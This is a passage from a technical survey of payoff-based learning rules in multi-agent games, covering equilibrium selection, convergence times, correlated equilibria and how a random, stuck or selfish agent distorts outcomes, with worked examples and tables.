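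|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | 60 | Agent 2 | 10 | 60 − 10k |
| (A, B) | 40 | Agent 1 | 10 | 40 − 10k |
| (B, A) | 47 | Agent 1 | 6 | 47 − 6k |
| (B, B) | 30 | Agent 2 | 3 | 30 − 3k |

The agents mostly play (A, A) if k is below 3.25, (B, A) if k is between 3.25 and about 5.67, and (B, B) if k is higher. They never favour (A, B), which is as unstable as (A, A) and has lower welfare.

The choice of k can therefore halve welfare. In this game, the acceptance functions from the coordination game (k = 0.01/0.001 = 10) satisfy all the bounds but select (B, B), the joint action with the lowest welfare. A designer who doesn't know whether the game has a pure equilibrium should therefore make F steep and G nearly flat. This does no harm in the limit if the game has one, because the choice among equilibria depends only on F.

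Taupin and colleagues have since proposed faster variants with the same kind of trade-off. Kiremitci and Sayin's method handles this trade-off with a threshold instead. Each agent picks an action for a whole phase, plays it most of the time and occasionally tries the others. At the end, the agent can approve the phase only if the chosen action's average payoff was within some tolerance of the best action's. The method aims for the joint action with the highest welfare among those that pass this test for every agent. In the game above, a tolerance of 3 allows only (B, B), and a tolerance of 6 also allows (B, A). A tolerance of 10 allows every joint action, so the target becomes (A, A).

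A tolerance can also raise welfare in games that do have an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, a tolerance of 0.3 is enough to make (A, A) the target, whereas log-linear trial-and-error learning always leads to (B, B).

### Which equilibrium is best?

Like the welfare-maximizing rule, log-linear trial-and-error learning compares payoffs between agents, so an agent whose payoffs are on a larger scale counts for more. Agents can also use different acceptance functions, which need not be linear. Pradelski and Young show that as long as these functions slope downwards and respect the bounds, the agents still reach a pure equilibrium if there is one, and no other pure equilibrium would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. The agents can also experiment at different rates, if all the rates shrink in proportion to ε.

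With the welfare-maximizing rule, a wrong scale could lead the agents in the prisoner's dilemma to an outcome where one of them gets nothing. With the rule in this section, a wrong scale can only change which equilibrium the agents reach, provided the game has one.

*How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) shows that agents can also learn to play, in the long run, an approximate equilibrium that maximizes the payoff of the worst-off agent rather than the sum of payoffs. Each agent holds beliefs about how the others behave, responds to them almost optimally, and tests them against what it observes over a long period. It replaces a belief that fails the test, and occasionally replaces one that passes. The probability of replacing a belief that passes shrinks as the noise does, and shrinks faster when the agent expects to earn more.

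The two rules select equilibria by different criteria because the noise acts at a different point in each. In Pradelski and Young's rule, all equilibria are equally hard to leave and everyone has to accept a new one, so the sum of the payoffs determines which is selected. In Wang and Wu's rule, the agent with the lowest payoff is the most likely to upset the current outcome, so its payoff determines how long the outcome lasts. If one equilibrium gives two agents payoffs of 9 and 2 and another gives them 5 and 5, Pradelski and Young's rule favors the first, which has the higher sum, and Wang and Wu's favors the second, which has the higher minimum.

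Wang and Wu apply their result to firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce and can react to signals about recent play. If the firms are patient enough, remember enough and receive accurate enough signals, suitable learning parameters make every stochastically stable outcome collusive, meaning that even the least profitable firm earns more than in the one-shot equilibrium. If the firms are identical, their profits can come arbitrarily close to those of a monopoly. This is good for the firms, but their customers' losses don't count towards welfare because customers aren't agents in the game.

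### Why play can't settle for good

Agents using log-linear trial-and-error learning keep leaving the best equilibrium and coming back. A rule under which they eventually stayed would make the share of rounds spent at pure equilibria converge to 1. *Completely Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibria* (Babichenko 2010) proves that no completely uncoupled rule with finite memory does this in almost all games that have a pure equilibrium. The journal version (Babichenko 2012) also rules out play itself converging with certainty, without mentioning a limit on memory.

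The prisoner's dilemma shows why play can't converge in every game. Suppose some rule did make play converge in every game. The rule would also have to work for a lone agent that gets 0.5 from A and 0.2 from B. After some finite sequence of choices, this agent would have to play A forever with probability above 1/2.

Now let two agents use the same rule in the prisoner's dilemma. By chance, both may make the same choices as the lone agent during that sequence. They then play only (A, A) and (B, B), so each receives 0.5 from A and 0.2 from B, just as the lone agent did. After that, with probability above 1/4, both play A forever. But (A, A) isn't an equilibrium, because either agent would get 0.8 by playing B while the other plays A, and neither ever finds this out.

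Agents that never stop experimenting don't get stuck like this, because sooner or later one of them tries B while the other plays A. Their experiments also interrupt any equilibrium they reach, so at a fixed ε they can't play it all the time. But a designer can bring the share of time they spend in equilibrium as close to 1 as desired by choosing a small enough ε. Babichenko's theorem is about whether one rule can bring that share all the way to 1, while Pradelski and Young's is about reaching a high share, with a different ε for each target.

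Two changes to the problem make convergence possible in almost all games. One is to tell each agent how many agents there are, or to give each agent its own number. Talebi reports this as another of Babichenko's results. Knowing how many agents there are lets an agent behave differently alone than in a pair, while having different numbers lets the two agents in a pair avoid always moving together. The other change is to accept approximate equilibria in which agents randomize. An agent can then keep testing its other actions with small probability without leaving the equilibrium, because the tests are part of its randomized behaviour.

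### Equilibria with a shared signal

Sometimes agents can do better than the best pure equilibrium without giving up stability entirely. Borowski, Marden and Shamma (2015), in *Learning Efficient Correlated Equilibria*, give an example in which the row agent chooses T, M or B and the column agent chooses L, M or R:

| Joint action | Row agent's payoff | Column agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| (T, R) | 0.85 | 0.75 |
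| (B, L) | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| (M, L) | 1 | 0 |
| (T, M) | 0 | 1 |
| Any other | 0 | 0 |

Welfare is highest at (T, R) and (B, L), where it is 1.6, but neither is an equilibrium. At (T, R) the column agent would gain by switching to M, and at (B, L) the row agent would. The best pure equilibria, (M, L) and (T, M), have a welfare of only 1.

Suppose both agents see the same random number between 0 and 1 before each round. They play (T, R) if it is below 1/2 and (B, L) otherwise, so each gets 0.8 on average. An agent that always played the same action instead would get at most 0.5. This probability distribution over joint actions is a coarse correlated equilibrium, meaning that no agent would gain on average by committing to a single action. Agents that randomize independently can't produce this distribution, because they would sometimes play (T, L) or (B, R). A coarse correlated equilibrium is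 efficient if no other has higher expected welfare.

This form of stability is weaker than a pure equilibrium's. A row agent that looks at the number first can play M whenever the column agent is about to play L, and get 1 instead of 0.75. No agent could gain this way in an ordinary correlated equilibrium, and Borowski and colleagues say a mild variant of their rule could lead to one.

In their rule, a strategy divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal parts, up to some maximum number, and assigns an action to each part. Each agent has a baseline strategy and is either content or discontent. Time is divided into periods with three long phases:

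1. **Evaluation.** Everyone plays their baseline strategy and records its average payoff.
2. **Trial.** A content agent usually keeps its baseline strategy, but with probability ε^c it commits to one fixed action for the whole phase, where c is greater than n. A discontent agent tries a random strategy.
3. **Acceptance.** A content agent that experimented repeats the new action if it beat the baseline by more than a small margin, and otherwise returns to the baseline. A discontent agent repeats its trial strategy.

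At the end of the period, a content agent that didn't experiment becomes discontent if its payoff in the acceptance phase was clearly below its baseline. Otherwise, it becomes discontent with probability ε^(2c). A content agent that experimented stays content with the strategy it used in the acceptance phase. A discontent agent becomes content with probability ε^(1−u), where u is its average payoff in that phase.

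The acceptance phase has the same purpose as the watchful mood. At a coarse correlated equilibrium, no fixed action gives a higher payoff than the baseline, so an agent that experiments returns to its baseline before the others react. Leaving the equilibrium therefore has resistance 2c, whereas leaving a baseline that some fixed action improves on has resistance c. This difference outweighs any difference in welfare, because c is greater than n and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The agents most easily enter the coarse correlated equilibrium with the highest expected welfare, because they all have to accept their payoffs.

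Borowski and colleagues prove that, in an interdependent game, the probability that agents play the best coarse correlated equilibrium their strategies can produce is as close to 1 as desired if ε is small enough and enough time has passed. In the example, strategies need at least two parts. If the available strategies can't produce any coarse correlated equilibrium, the agents maximize expected welfare.

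The theorem requires extremely long phases, since the agents have to measure average payoffs very accurately. With two agents and ε = 0.01, each phase lasts more than ten billion rounds. Borowski and colleagues kept the margin at 0.14 in their simulations, which allows much shorter phases. They ran the example 20 times at each noise level, for 100,000 iterations per run, and measured how often the agents played the efficient arrangement in the second half:

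| ε | Share of time at the efficient coarse correlated equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | 9% |
| 0.1 | 16% |
| 0.015 | 84% |
| 0.01 | 87% |

They didn't try smaller values of ε because learning becomes much slower.

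## How long does it take to get there?

The guarantees so far are about the long run, and how long agents take to get there depends on the noise. With less noise, agents eventually spend more of their time at the target, but they take longer to reach it because they make fewer of the mistakes or experiments they need to leave a worse joint action.

### The price of less noise

In the earlier coordination game, the potential is 3 at (A, A), 2 at (B, B) and 0 at the mismatches, so agents using log-linear learning end up mostly at (A, A). Suppose they start at (B, B) with β = 5. The revising agent switches to A about once in 22,000 rounds. If the same agent revises next, it almost certainly switches back to B, but if the other agent revises next, it almost certainly switches to A too. About half of these switches are therefore reversed, and the agents need about 44,000 rounds on average to reach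 (A, A).

| β | Long-run share of time at (A, A) | Average rounds from (B, B) to (A, A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 18 |
| 2 | 88% | 112 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 44,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 970 million |

When β is large, the share of time spent away from (A, A) shrinks like e^(−β), while the wait grows like 2e^(2β). Making that share ten times smaller makes the wait a hundred times longer.

The usual measure of speed is the mixing time, the number of rounds until the distribution of the current state is close to the stationary distribution, whatever the starting point. "Close" often means that the two distributions differ by at most 1/4 in the probability they assign to any set of states. By this standard, the mixing time at β = 5 is about 60,000 rounds.

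Under the welfare-maximizing rule, how long the agents take depends heavily on where they start. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3/4 and 4/5, c = 2 and ε = 0.001, two agents who start out discontent settle after about 73 rounds on average, and 97% of the time they settle at the best joint action. If they start out settled at another joint action, they stay there for about 500,000 rounds on average, until one of them experiments.

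Adding agents makes experiments much rarer, because c has to be at least n. With ten agents, c = 10 and the same ε, each agent experiments with probability 10⁻³⁰, so the group waits about 10²⁹ rounds for the first experiment. At a billion rounds per second, that would take about three trillion years. Starting out discontent helps less than it does with two agents, because if each of the ten gets 0.7 at the best joint action, there is only a one in a billion chance that they all accept it each time they play it.

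With a larger ε, agents experiment more often, but the best joint action is selected less strongly. Let p = ε^c be the probability that a content agent experiments. Ignoring constant factors, a joint action whose welfare is g below the best is played p^(g/c) times as often as the best one in the long run. For g = 0.7 and p = 10⁻⁶, this ratio is 0.8% with two agents (c = 2) but 38% with ten (c = 10).

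*Performance Analysis of Trial and Error Algorithms* (Gaveau, Le Martret and Assaad, 2017) compares the welfare-maximizing rule with log-linear trial-and-error learning in a game about radio channels. Each agent picks a channel and gets a payoff of 1 if nobody else is using it and 0 otherwise, and there are at least as many channels as agents. Even with three agents and three channels, the Markov chain has 373,248 states, so the researchers merged equivalent states and left out unlikely transitions. In the numerical results, the time to reach a collision-free arrangement grows exponentially with the number of agents under the welfare-maximizing rule, but only polynomially under log-linear trial-and-error learning.

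The main reason is that agents using log-linear trial-and-error learning experiment with probability ε regardless of how many agents there are. Suppose ten agents share ten channels, two of them collide and one channel is free. At ε = 0.001, one of the two tries the free channel after about 4,500 rounds. Under the welfare-maximizing rule with c = 10, the first experiment of any kind again happens after about 10²⁹ rounds. However, this game suits log-linear trial-and-error learning unusually well. That rule favours better equilibria only weakly, but every pure equilibrium here is free of collisions and therefore optimal.

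### A bound for every potential game

Maddux and colleagues prove an upper bound on the time log-linear learning needs in any potential game where each agent has k ≥ 4 actions and where payoffs and potential lie between 0 and 1. The aim is to bring the expected potential within δ of its maximum. They split the shortfall into two parts:

- **Stationary error.** Even in the long run, the agents sometimes play joint actions with a lower potential. A large enough β keeps this loss below δ/2.
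- **Mixing error.** After finitely many rounds, the distribution of play still differs from the stationary one. Waiting long enough keeps this loss below δ/2 too.

Let Δ be the gap between the highest and the second-highest potential, and let s be the number of joint actions whose potential is within δ/2 of the maximum. The first part requires

β = ln[(kⁿ − s)(4/δ − 1)/s] / max{δ/2, Δ},

and the second part then requires

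t = (25n²k⁵ / 16π²) · e^(4β) · [ln ln kⁿ + ln β + 2 ln(4/δ)]

rounds. A large gap Δ helps because a smaller β is then enough to keep the agents at the maximum. The factor e^(4β) comes from multiplying several worst cases. The rarest joint action can have a long-run share of order e^(−β), which contributes one factor of e^β. The least likely choice of an agent can also have a probability of order e^(−β), and this probability enters the proof cubed.

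Consider two agents with four actions each, δ = 0.1, Δ = 0.2 and a single best joint action. The formulas give β ≈ 31.9 and a bound of t ≈ 1.7 × 10⁵⁹ rounds. The true time is far shorter. Suppose both agents always get the same payoff, which is 1 at the best joint action, 0.8 at another equilibrium that differs from it in both agents' actions, and 0 everywhere else. Agents who start at the worse equilibrium have to give up 0.8 to leave it, which takes on the order of e^(0.8β), or about 10¹¹ rounds. This is 48 orders of magnitude below the bound, but still very long for a game whose 16 joint actions the agents could try in 16 rounds.

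Maddux and colleagues also summarize their result as a time of order n²k⁵(kⁿ/δ)^(1/max{δ, Δ}), up to logarithmic terms. This formula drops the 4 from e^(4β). In the example, it gives about 4 × 10¹⁴ rounds, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷ with the 4 restored to the exponent.

The time is polynomial in 1/δ only if the gap in potential, Δ, stays fixed. Earlier bounds were exponential in 1/δ. At Δ = 0.2, the time grows like (1/δ)²⁰, and at Δ = 0.02 like (1/δ)²⁰⁰. The gap tends to shrink as agents are added, because the potential has to stay between 0 and 1. For example, if the potential Φ is welfare divided by the number of agents n, a welfare gap of 0.2 becomes a potential gap of 0.02 with ten agents.

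One of the paper's two variants is binary log-linear learning, in which the revising agent compares only two payoffs instead of k. Its bound is only eight times as large. Maddux and colleagues ask whether this means that comparing two payoffs is enough or that their bounds are loose. The example suggests that the bounds are too loose to settle the question.

In the other variant, each payoff an agent observes can be wrong by up to ξ. The expected potential then falls short by an additional amount proportional to βξ, with a very large constant. In the two-agent example, ξ would have to be below roughly 10⁻²⁰ to keep this additional loss under 0.1. The theorem therefore proves that log-linear learning tolerates some error, but not that it tolerates errors as large as a real sensor's.

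### Why some games must be slow

In some potential games, the time to reach an efficient outcome grows exponentially with the number of agents, and no better analysis can change that. Suppose every agent gets a payoff of 1 at one unknown joint action and 0 at all others. In each round, one agent revises and learns the payoffs of its own k actions with the other agents' actions fixed, so the group checks at most k joint actions per round. Ten agents with five actions each need about a million rounds for an even chance of finding the joint action with payoff 1.

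Games with more structure can be hard too, since maximizing Φ is NP-hard in general, as Maddux and colleagues point out. For example, a logical formula can define a game with one agent per variable, where each agent chooses "true" or "false" and everyone's payoff is the share of clauses satisfied. If log-linear learning always came close to the maximum in a number of rounds polynomial in n, a computer could solve NP-hard problems quickly by simulating the agents. Most computer scientists believe this is impossible.

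Some learning rules without deliberate mistakes are slow to find any equilibrium, even an inefficient one. In "follow the regularized leader", each agent adds up what each action would have earned in all past rounds and favours those with the highest totals. One version uses the log-linear formula with these totals in place of current payoffs. *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) proves that two agents with m actions each can need a number of rounds exponential in m log m to get close to an equilibrium. Fictitious play, in which agents always choose the action with the highest total, can take time doubly exponential in the number of agents.

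The difficulty comes from the rules' long memory. Two agents who took turns switching to better replies would reach a pure equilibrium in fewer than m² switches, because each switch raises the potential, so they never return to an earlier joint action. But that equilibrium might be a poor one, and without noise they would never leave it.

### Games that are fast

Agents learn quickly if nothing traps them on the way, as when each agent has a dominant action, one that is best whatever the others do. *Logit Dynamics with Concurrent Updates for Local Interaction Games* (Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues, 2012) shows that the mixing time in such games has an upper bound that doesn't depend on β, even if all agents revise at once. An agent with k actions picks its dominant action with probability at least 1/k at any noise level, so reducing the noise can't trap the group in other actions. The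 prisoner's dilemma is such a game, so agents using log-linear learning quickly reach (B, B), the joint action with the lowest welfare.

**Interchangeable agents.** If payoffs depend only on how many agents choose each action, it is enough to track these counts. A hundred agents with two actions each have about 10³⁰ joint actions but only 101 possible counts. Maddux and colleagues report that Shah and Shin used this in 2010 to prove that the convergence time of a modified form of log-linear learning grows at most linearly with the number of agents. Borowski and Marden extended the result to several groups of interchangeable agents.

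The linear growth has a large constant. Up to logarithmic terms, the bound is n(kλ/δ)^(k/δ), where k is the number of actions and λ measures how sharply the potential can change. With two actions, λ = 1 and δ = 0.1, the number of agents is multiplied by 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶. So the theorem limits how much adding agents can slow the process, but it doesn't show that the process is fast.

**Sparse networks.** Suppose 100 agents each choose A or B. An agent gets 1.2 from a neighbour if both play A, 1 if both play B and 0 if they differ, and it earns the average across its neighbours. Everyone starts with B. If the agents form a ring, with two neighbours each, the first agent to switch to A sees its earnings fall from 1 to 0. Its neighbours would then each earn 0.6 from A and 0.5 from B, so they tend to switch too, and A spreads around the ring.

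If everyone is instead a neighbour of everyone else, switching to A doesn't pay until 46 of an agent's 99 neighbours have done so. The agents who switch before that give up about 23 in total. At β = 5, most of the ring plays A after a few thousand rounds, whereas the fully connected group needs around 10²³. (These agents are interchangeable too, but Shah and Shin's result concerns a modified rule with much more noise.)

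Ellison compared these two networks in 1993, using a slightly different learning rule. According to *Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games* (Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues, 2011), Montanari and Saberi later related the waiting time under log-linear learning to the connectivity of the network. In the worst case, the time grows exponentially with the number of agents.

Kreindler and Young showed that a better action can spread quickly in any network if its advantage is large enough and agents make enough mistakes. For example, in a large, fully connected group with β of about 2.9, an agent whose neighbors all play B chooses A in 5% of its revisions. If A's payoff is 1.2, the share of agents playing A gets stuck at about 8%, because at that point as many agents switch back to B as switch to A. If A's payoff is 2.5, each increase in the share attracts still more agents, so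 the share grows until nearly everyone plays A, without having to wait for a rare coincidence of mistakes.

### What an observer sees in the meantime

When the mixing time is long, the stationary distribution is a poor predictor of what anyone would observe. In the coordination game at β = 5, two agents who start at (B, B) have only about a 2% chance of reaching (A, A) within the first 1,000 rounds. Someone who watched only those rounds would conclude that the agents had settled permanently at (B, B).

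In their 2011 paper, Auletta and colleagues call a distribution metastable if a process that starts from it stays close to it for a long time. They also measure how long the process takes to get close to such a distribution from a given starting point. This separates the quick early phase from the long phase that follows.

In a fully connected network where both actions are equally good, agents who start with a large majority for one action come close to unanimity in a number of rounds polynomial in n. If β is large enough, they then stay there for longer than any polynomial in n, so the starting majority predicts their play for a very long time. On a ring, the agents also come close to a metastable distribution in polynomial time, from any start. This distribution is a mixture of "everyone plays A" and "everyone plays B", and if both actions are equally good, the probability of each is close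 to the share of agents who played that action at the start.

A metastable distribution can be spread over many joint actions. Suppose 30 agents choose between two actions, and each gets 1 if they all choose the same one and 0 otherwise. Unless the other 29 all agree, a revising agent gets 0 from either action and chooses at random. The group therefore wanders among about a billion joint actions, usually for hundreds of millions of rounds, before it coordinates. It leaves each joint action quickly, but the distribution over joint actions barely changes during that time.

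### Ways to speed it up

Jaleel and Shamma show that log-linear learning and Metropolis learning, which needs only two payoffs per revision, give each joint action the same long-run share of time but can differ in speed. Under either rule, the time to escape from a trap is of order e^(βH), where H depends on the resistances of the moves out of it. For any set of joint actions that is a trap under both rules, H is no larger under Metropolis learning, because resistance is the loss compared with the current action under that rule and with the best action under log-linear learning. So agents with more information don't necessarily find the potential maximizer sooner.

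Agents can start with a lot of noise and reduce it over time, but not too quickly. Taupin and colleagues find the fastest safe rate using known results on simulated annealing, an optimization method that gradually lowers a "temperature". Let ε_t be the noise level in round t, and let Γ be the largest resistance the process must overcome to escape any trap. The probability of being in a state with the lowest stochastic potential goes to 1 exactly when the sum of ε_t^Γ over all rounds is infinite. The noise can therefore fall about as fast as t^(−1/Γ), but no faster power of t works.

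In the coordination game, the trap is (B, B) and Γ = 2, so β can grow like half the logarithm of t. β then reaches 5 after about 22,000 rounds and 10 after about 485 million. Under the welfare-maximizing rule, Γ = c. With ten agents and c = 10, the noise level t^(−1/10) takes 10¹⁰ rounds to fall to 0.1 and 10²⁰ to fall to 0.01.

If the designer knows the number of rounds N in advance and uses the best schedule for it, the probability of ending in the wrong state falls like N^(−α). The exponent α is the smallest ratio, across all traps, of a trap's excess stochastic potential to the resistance of escaping from it.

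| Game and rule | α | Extra rounds needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination game, log-linear learning | 1/2 | 4 times as many |
| Prisoner's dilemma, welfare-maximizing rule, c = 2 | 0.7/2 = 0.35 | about 7 times as many |
| Ten agents, same rule and welfare gap, c = 10 | 0.7/10 = 0.07 | about 20,000 times as many |

These are the same rates as with fixed noise, so lowering the noise gradually doesn't avoid the trade-off, but the error does eventually go to zero. Taupin and colleagues consider such schedules slow in practice and suggest that exponentially falling noise may work better, even though the agents can then get stuck. The simulation by Ramesh and colleagues, described earlier, used a schedule of this kind.

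**Improved trial-and-error learning.** Taupin and colleagues also change log-linear trial-and-error learning itself. They assume agents know the highest payoff they could get, which is set to 1. An agent whose benchmark payoff is 1 stops experimenting because it has nothing to gain. An agent that receives 1 can accept it without resistance.

If some joint action gives every agent a payoff of 1, the agents are certain to reach such a joint action eventually and then never leave it. The noise no longer has to be small, which removes the trade-off in these games. In Pradelski and Young's coordination game, for example, each agent receives 40 at (A, A) and 50 at (B, B). With ε = 0.1, agents at (A, A) both try B in the same round about once in 100 rounds. If they know that 50 is the maximum, they then accept it, stop experimenting and stay at (B, B). Under the original rule, ε had to be about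 10⁻⁸ for the agents to favour (B, B) clearly.

In games where the agents can't all get the maximum payoff of 1 at once, the improved rule still needs small noise, but it can favour better equilibria more strongly. The original bounds kept the agents' combined resistance to accepting a joint action below 1/2. The new bounds allow it to come close to 1, provided that content agents accept improvements more readily. At ε = 0.001, differences in welfare can then favour one equilibrium over another by a factor of up to about 1,000, instead of 32. A wind farm would probably benefit only from this stronger preference for better equilibria, because turbines in each other's wakes can't all produce their maximum power at the same time.

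## What happens if one agent does not follow the rule?

The guarantees for payoff-based rules assume that every agent follows the same rule. This is a strong assumption in a large system, where a controller can break down or an agent's owner may prefer a different outcome. Shah and Marden let all agents but one follow the welfare-maximizing rule and study how the remaining agent, the deviant, affects the outcome. The deviant plays at random ("confused"), always plays the same action ("stubborn") or pursues its own payoff. The first two types come from *Robustness of Stochastic Learning Dynamics to Player Heterogeneity in Games* (Jaleel, Abbas and Shamma, 2019), which showed that a single such player can, under certain conditions, change the long-run behaviour of a whole population.

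### An agent that plays at random

If one agent plays at random, all the others are discontent in every stochastically stable state. The random agent acts like a discontent agent, so discontent spreads from it to the others. Normally the disruption ends when all agents accept the same joint action, but the random agent never stops changing its action.

If one agent does not follow the rule, the agents can end up playing all joint actions equally often as the noise goes to zero. In Shah and Marden's prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets 0.5 at (A, A) and 0.2 at (B, B), and if only one agent plays B, it gets 0.8 and the other gets 0. Playing all four joint actions equally often lowers welfare, the sum of the two payoffs, from 1 at (A, A) to an average of 0.75. In a wind farm, one faulty controller that kept changing its turbine's setting could keep all the other turbines searching for new settings.

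### An agent that never changes its action

Suppose that agent 1 always plays A, its part of the best joint action. Agent 2 gets 0.5 from A and 0.8 from B. If agent 1 followed the rule, it would become discontent when agent 2 switched to B, and its random play would soon make agent 2 discontent too. Because agent 1 doesn't react, agent 2 is in effect playing alone. Leaving either action has resistance c, while accepting 0.8 has resistance 0.2 and accepting 0.5 has resistance 0.5, so agent 2 settles on B. Agent 1 gets 0, so welfare is 0.8.

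In general, the other agents behave as they would in a smaller game without the fixed agent. If the smaller game is interdependent, they maximize the sum of their own payoffs, excluding the fixed agent's. Shah and Marden call this sum residual welfare. For example, a turbine with a stuck setting still produces power, but the turbines upwind no longer reduce their own output to increase its output.

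The loss can be larger if the smaller game isn't interdependent. Shah and Marden give a game with three agents, whose payoffs appear in order:

| Agents 1 and 2 play | Agent 3 plays A | Agent 3 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | 0.1, 0, 0.1 | 0, 0.1, 0 |
| (A, B) | 0, 0.1, 0 | 0, 0.9, 0.1 |
| (B, A) | 0, 0.1, 0 | 0.1, 0, 0.1 |
| (B, B) | 0.1, 0, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0 |

This game is interdependent. Welfare is 1 at (A, B, B) and at most 0.2 everywhere else. Suppose agent 3 always plays B, which is again its part of the best joint action. Agent 1 then gets 0 from A and 0.1 from B, whatever agent 2 does. Agent 2 can no longer make agent 1 reconsider, so agent 1 favours B. When agent 1 plays B, agent 2 gets 0 from A and 0.1 from B, so the agents end up at (B, B, B). Agents 1 and 2 get 0.2 between them there, compared with 0.9 at (A, B, B).

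This result requires very small noise. The stochastic potential is 3c + 1.9 at (B, B, B) and 3c + 2 at (A, B, B), a difference of only 0.1. At ε = 0.001, agent 1 still plays A about a third of the time, and ε has to be about 10⁻¹⁰ for that share to fall below 10%.

The example also depends on payoff ties. If a game has no ties, fixing one agent's action leaves a smaller game that also has no ties and is also interdependent, so the other agents still maximize their residual welfare.

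### Why a different payoff-based rule wouldn't help

Shah and Marden prove that no completely uncoupled rule works in every interdependent game when one agent is random or fixed. The prisoner's dilemma proves this for a random agent, who plays B half the time, so the agents can't stay at (A, A) whatever the other one does. No rule of any kind could prevent this, so a fairer standard is that the other agents do as well as they can on average. Shah and Marden note that no completely uncoupled rule achieves this in every interdependent game either.

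The proof for a fixed agent compares the three-agent game with a second game that differs only in agent 2's payoff at (A, B, B), which is 0 instead of 0.9. Suppose agent 3 always plays B. To reach the best outcome, agent 1 has to play A in the first game and B in the second. But in both games it gets 0 from A and 0.1 from B, so, like the row agent in the earlier counterexample, it can't tell which game it is in. The proof holds whether "best" means the highest total welfare or the highest residual welfare.

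A change to the prisoner's dilemma shows that, for total welfare, the problem doesn't depend on ties. Suppose agent 1 always plays A but gets 0.6 at (A, B) instead of 0. The best joint action is now (A, B), so agent 2 should play B instead of A. But agent 2 gets 0.5 from A and 0.8 from B in both games, and it can't take agent 1's payoff into account if agent 1 never reacts.

### An agent that pursues its own payoff

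A selfish agent can shift the outcome by raising just one parameter, the b in its acceptance probability, ε^(b(1−u)). An agent's payoff counts for more if its b is higher than the others'. Shah and Marden allow values of b up to 1.

Suppose both agents in the prisoner's dilemma use b = 1/2, and agent 1 then switches to b = 1. The rule now maximizes 2U₁ + U₂, which is 1.6 at (B, A) and 1.5 at (A, A). The agents therefore end up at (B, A), where agent 1 gets 0.8 and agent 2 gets 0. Experimenting less often wouldn't have helped agent 1, because agent 1's c doesn't affect which joint action the rule selects.

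If agent 2 already uses b = 1, agent 1 can't gain this advantage within the permitted range, but a selfish agent has no reason to stay within it. If agent 1 uses b = 2, with c = 2, agent 1's payoff again counts twice and the rule selects (B, A).

Shah and Marden also design a rule that does more for the deviant. If the others follow the welfare-maximizing rule in an interdependent game, every stochastically stable joint action gives the deviant its highest possible payoff. The deviant never experiments while content. Instead, it occasionally becomes discontent even when nothing has changed, and does so more readily when its payoff is low. In the prisoner's dilemma, their example has these resistances:

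| Deviant's payoff | Becoming discontent | Accepting the payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.46 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.999 |

The total resistance for both agents to accept (B, A) is 0.27 + 1 = 1.27, which is less than the resistance of 1.46 for leaving it. At (A, A), accepting has a resistance of 0.88 + 0.5 = 1.38, while leaving has a resistance of only 0.24. (B, A) is the only joint action that is harder to leave than to enter, so it is the only stable one. By a rough calculation, at ε = 0.001 the agents are settled there about 70% of the time and choose more or less at random the rest of the time. The deviant earns about 0.67 on average, and the other agent earns about 0.11.

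The selfish rule succeeds because the deviant keeps disrupting play until agent 2 accepts a payoff of 0. If the deviant just always played B, agent 2 would respond with B and both would get 0.2. To set up the rule, the deviant has to know its highest payoff and the smallest difference between any two of its payoffs. It also needs the other agent to be compliant. If both agents used the selfish rule, no joint action would be harder to leave than to enter, and they would keep choosing at random, averaging 0.375 each.

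### Every welfare-maximizing rule creates a reason to cheat

This weakness isn't specific to one rule. Take any completely uncoupled rule that leads agents to a welfare-maximizing joint action in every interdependent game. Shah and Marden prove that in some interdependent game, some agent gains by switching to another completely uncoupled rule. The deviant in their proof keeps the original rule but distorts its own payoffs before feeding them in:

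1. The other agents see only their own payoffs. Play therefore unfolds exactly as it would in a game where the distorted payoffs were the deviant's real ones.
2. If the distortion keeps different payoffs different, that other game is interdependent too.
3. By assumption, the rule maximizes welfare in that game, which means the sum of the distorted payoffs and everyone else's true payoffs.
4. In the prisoner's dilemma, agent 1 can use the distortion described earlier, which turns 0.5 into 0.02 and 0.8 into 0.9. The rule then selects (B, A), so agent 1 really gets 0.8 instead of 0.5.

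If both agents do this, the sum is 0.04 at (A, A) and 0.9 at each of the two unequal joint actions. Under the welfare-maximizing rule, they divide their time equally between those two when the noise is small. Each gets 0.4 on average, less than if both had been honest.

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, found the same temptation with a different kind of learning. People give payoff information to software agents that minimize regret, meaning that over time the agents do about as well as the best single action would have. In one example, two firms with identical costs each earn 1/36 if they tell their agents the truth. If only one firm understates its costs, its agent produces more, the other firm's agent responds by producing less, and the dishonest firm earns 1/32. When both firms choose their reports strategically, each earns only 1/50. In another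 of their games, however, both users do better when both misreport.

### Would communication help?

In both theorems, Shah and Marden prove that trouble arises in at least one game, but not that it arises in every game. In the coordination game with payoffs of 4 and 5, both agents get their highest payoff at the best joint action, so neither can gain by deviating. A company that programs all the turbines in a wind farm has to worry about faults but not about selfish turbines.

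The company can also choose what a faulty turbine does. The other turbines can settle if the faulty one keeps a fixed setting, but not if its setting is random. However, a poorly chosen fixed setting can give lower welfare than a random one. In the prisoner's dilemma, welfare is 0.8 if the faulty agent always plays A, 0.75 if it plays at random and 0.4 if it always plays B.

Shah and Marden suggest that robust rules may need communication or coordination, because agents that see only their own payoffs can't tell when another agent isn't following the rule. Communication could help a lot with faults. If the farm measured a stuck turbine's output and sent it to the other turbines, they could take it into account again.

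Communication alone wouldn't stop a selfish agent, however. The distortion proof still holds if agents exchange messages, as long as nobody can check their payoffs, because the deviant can base its messages on distorted payoffs too. The others then see what they would see if those payoffs were real. To remove the incentive to distort, the group would need to verify payoffs or charge agents for the harm they cause, as with the congestion charges discussed earlier.

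### Fixed agents and adversaries in log-linear learning

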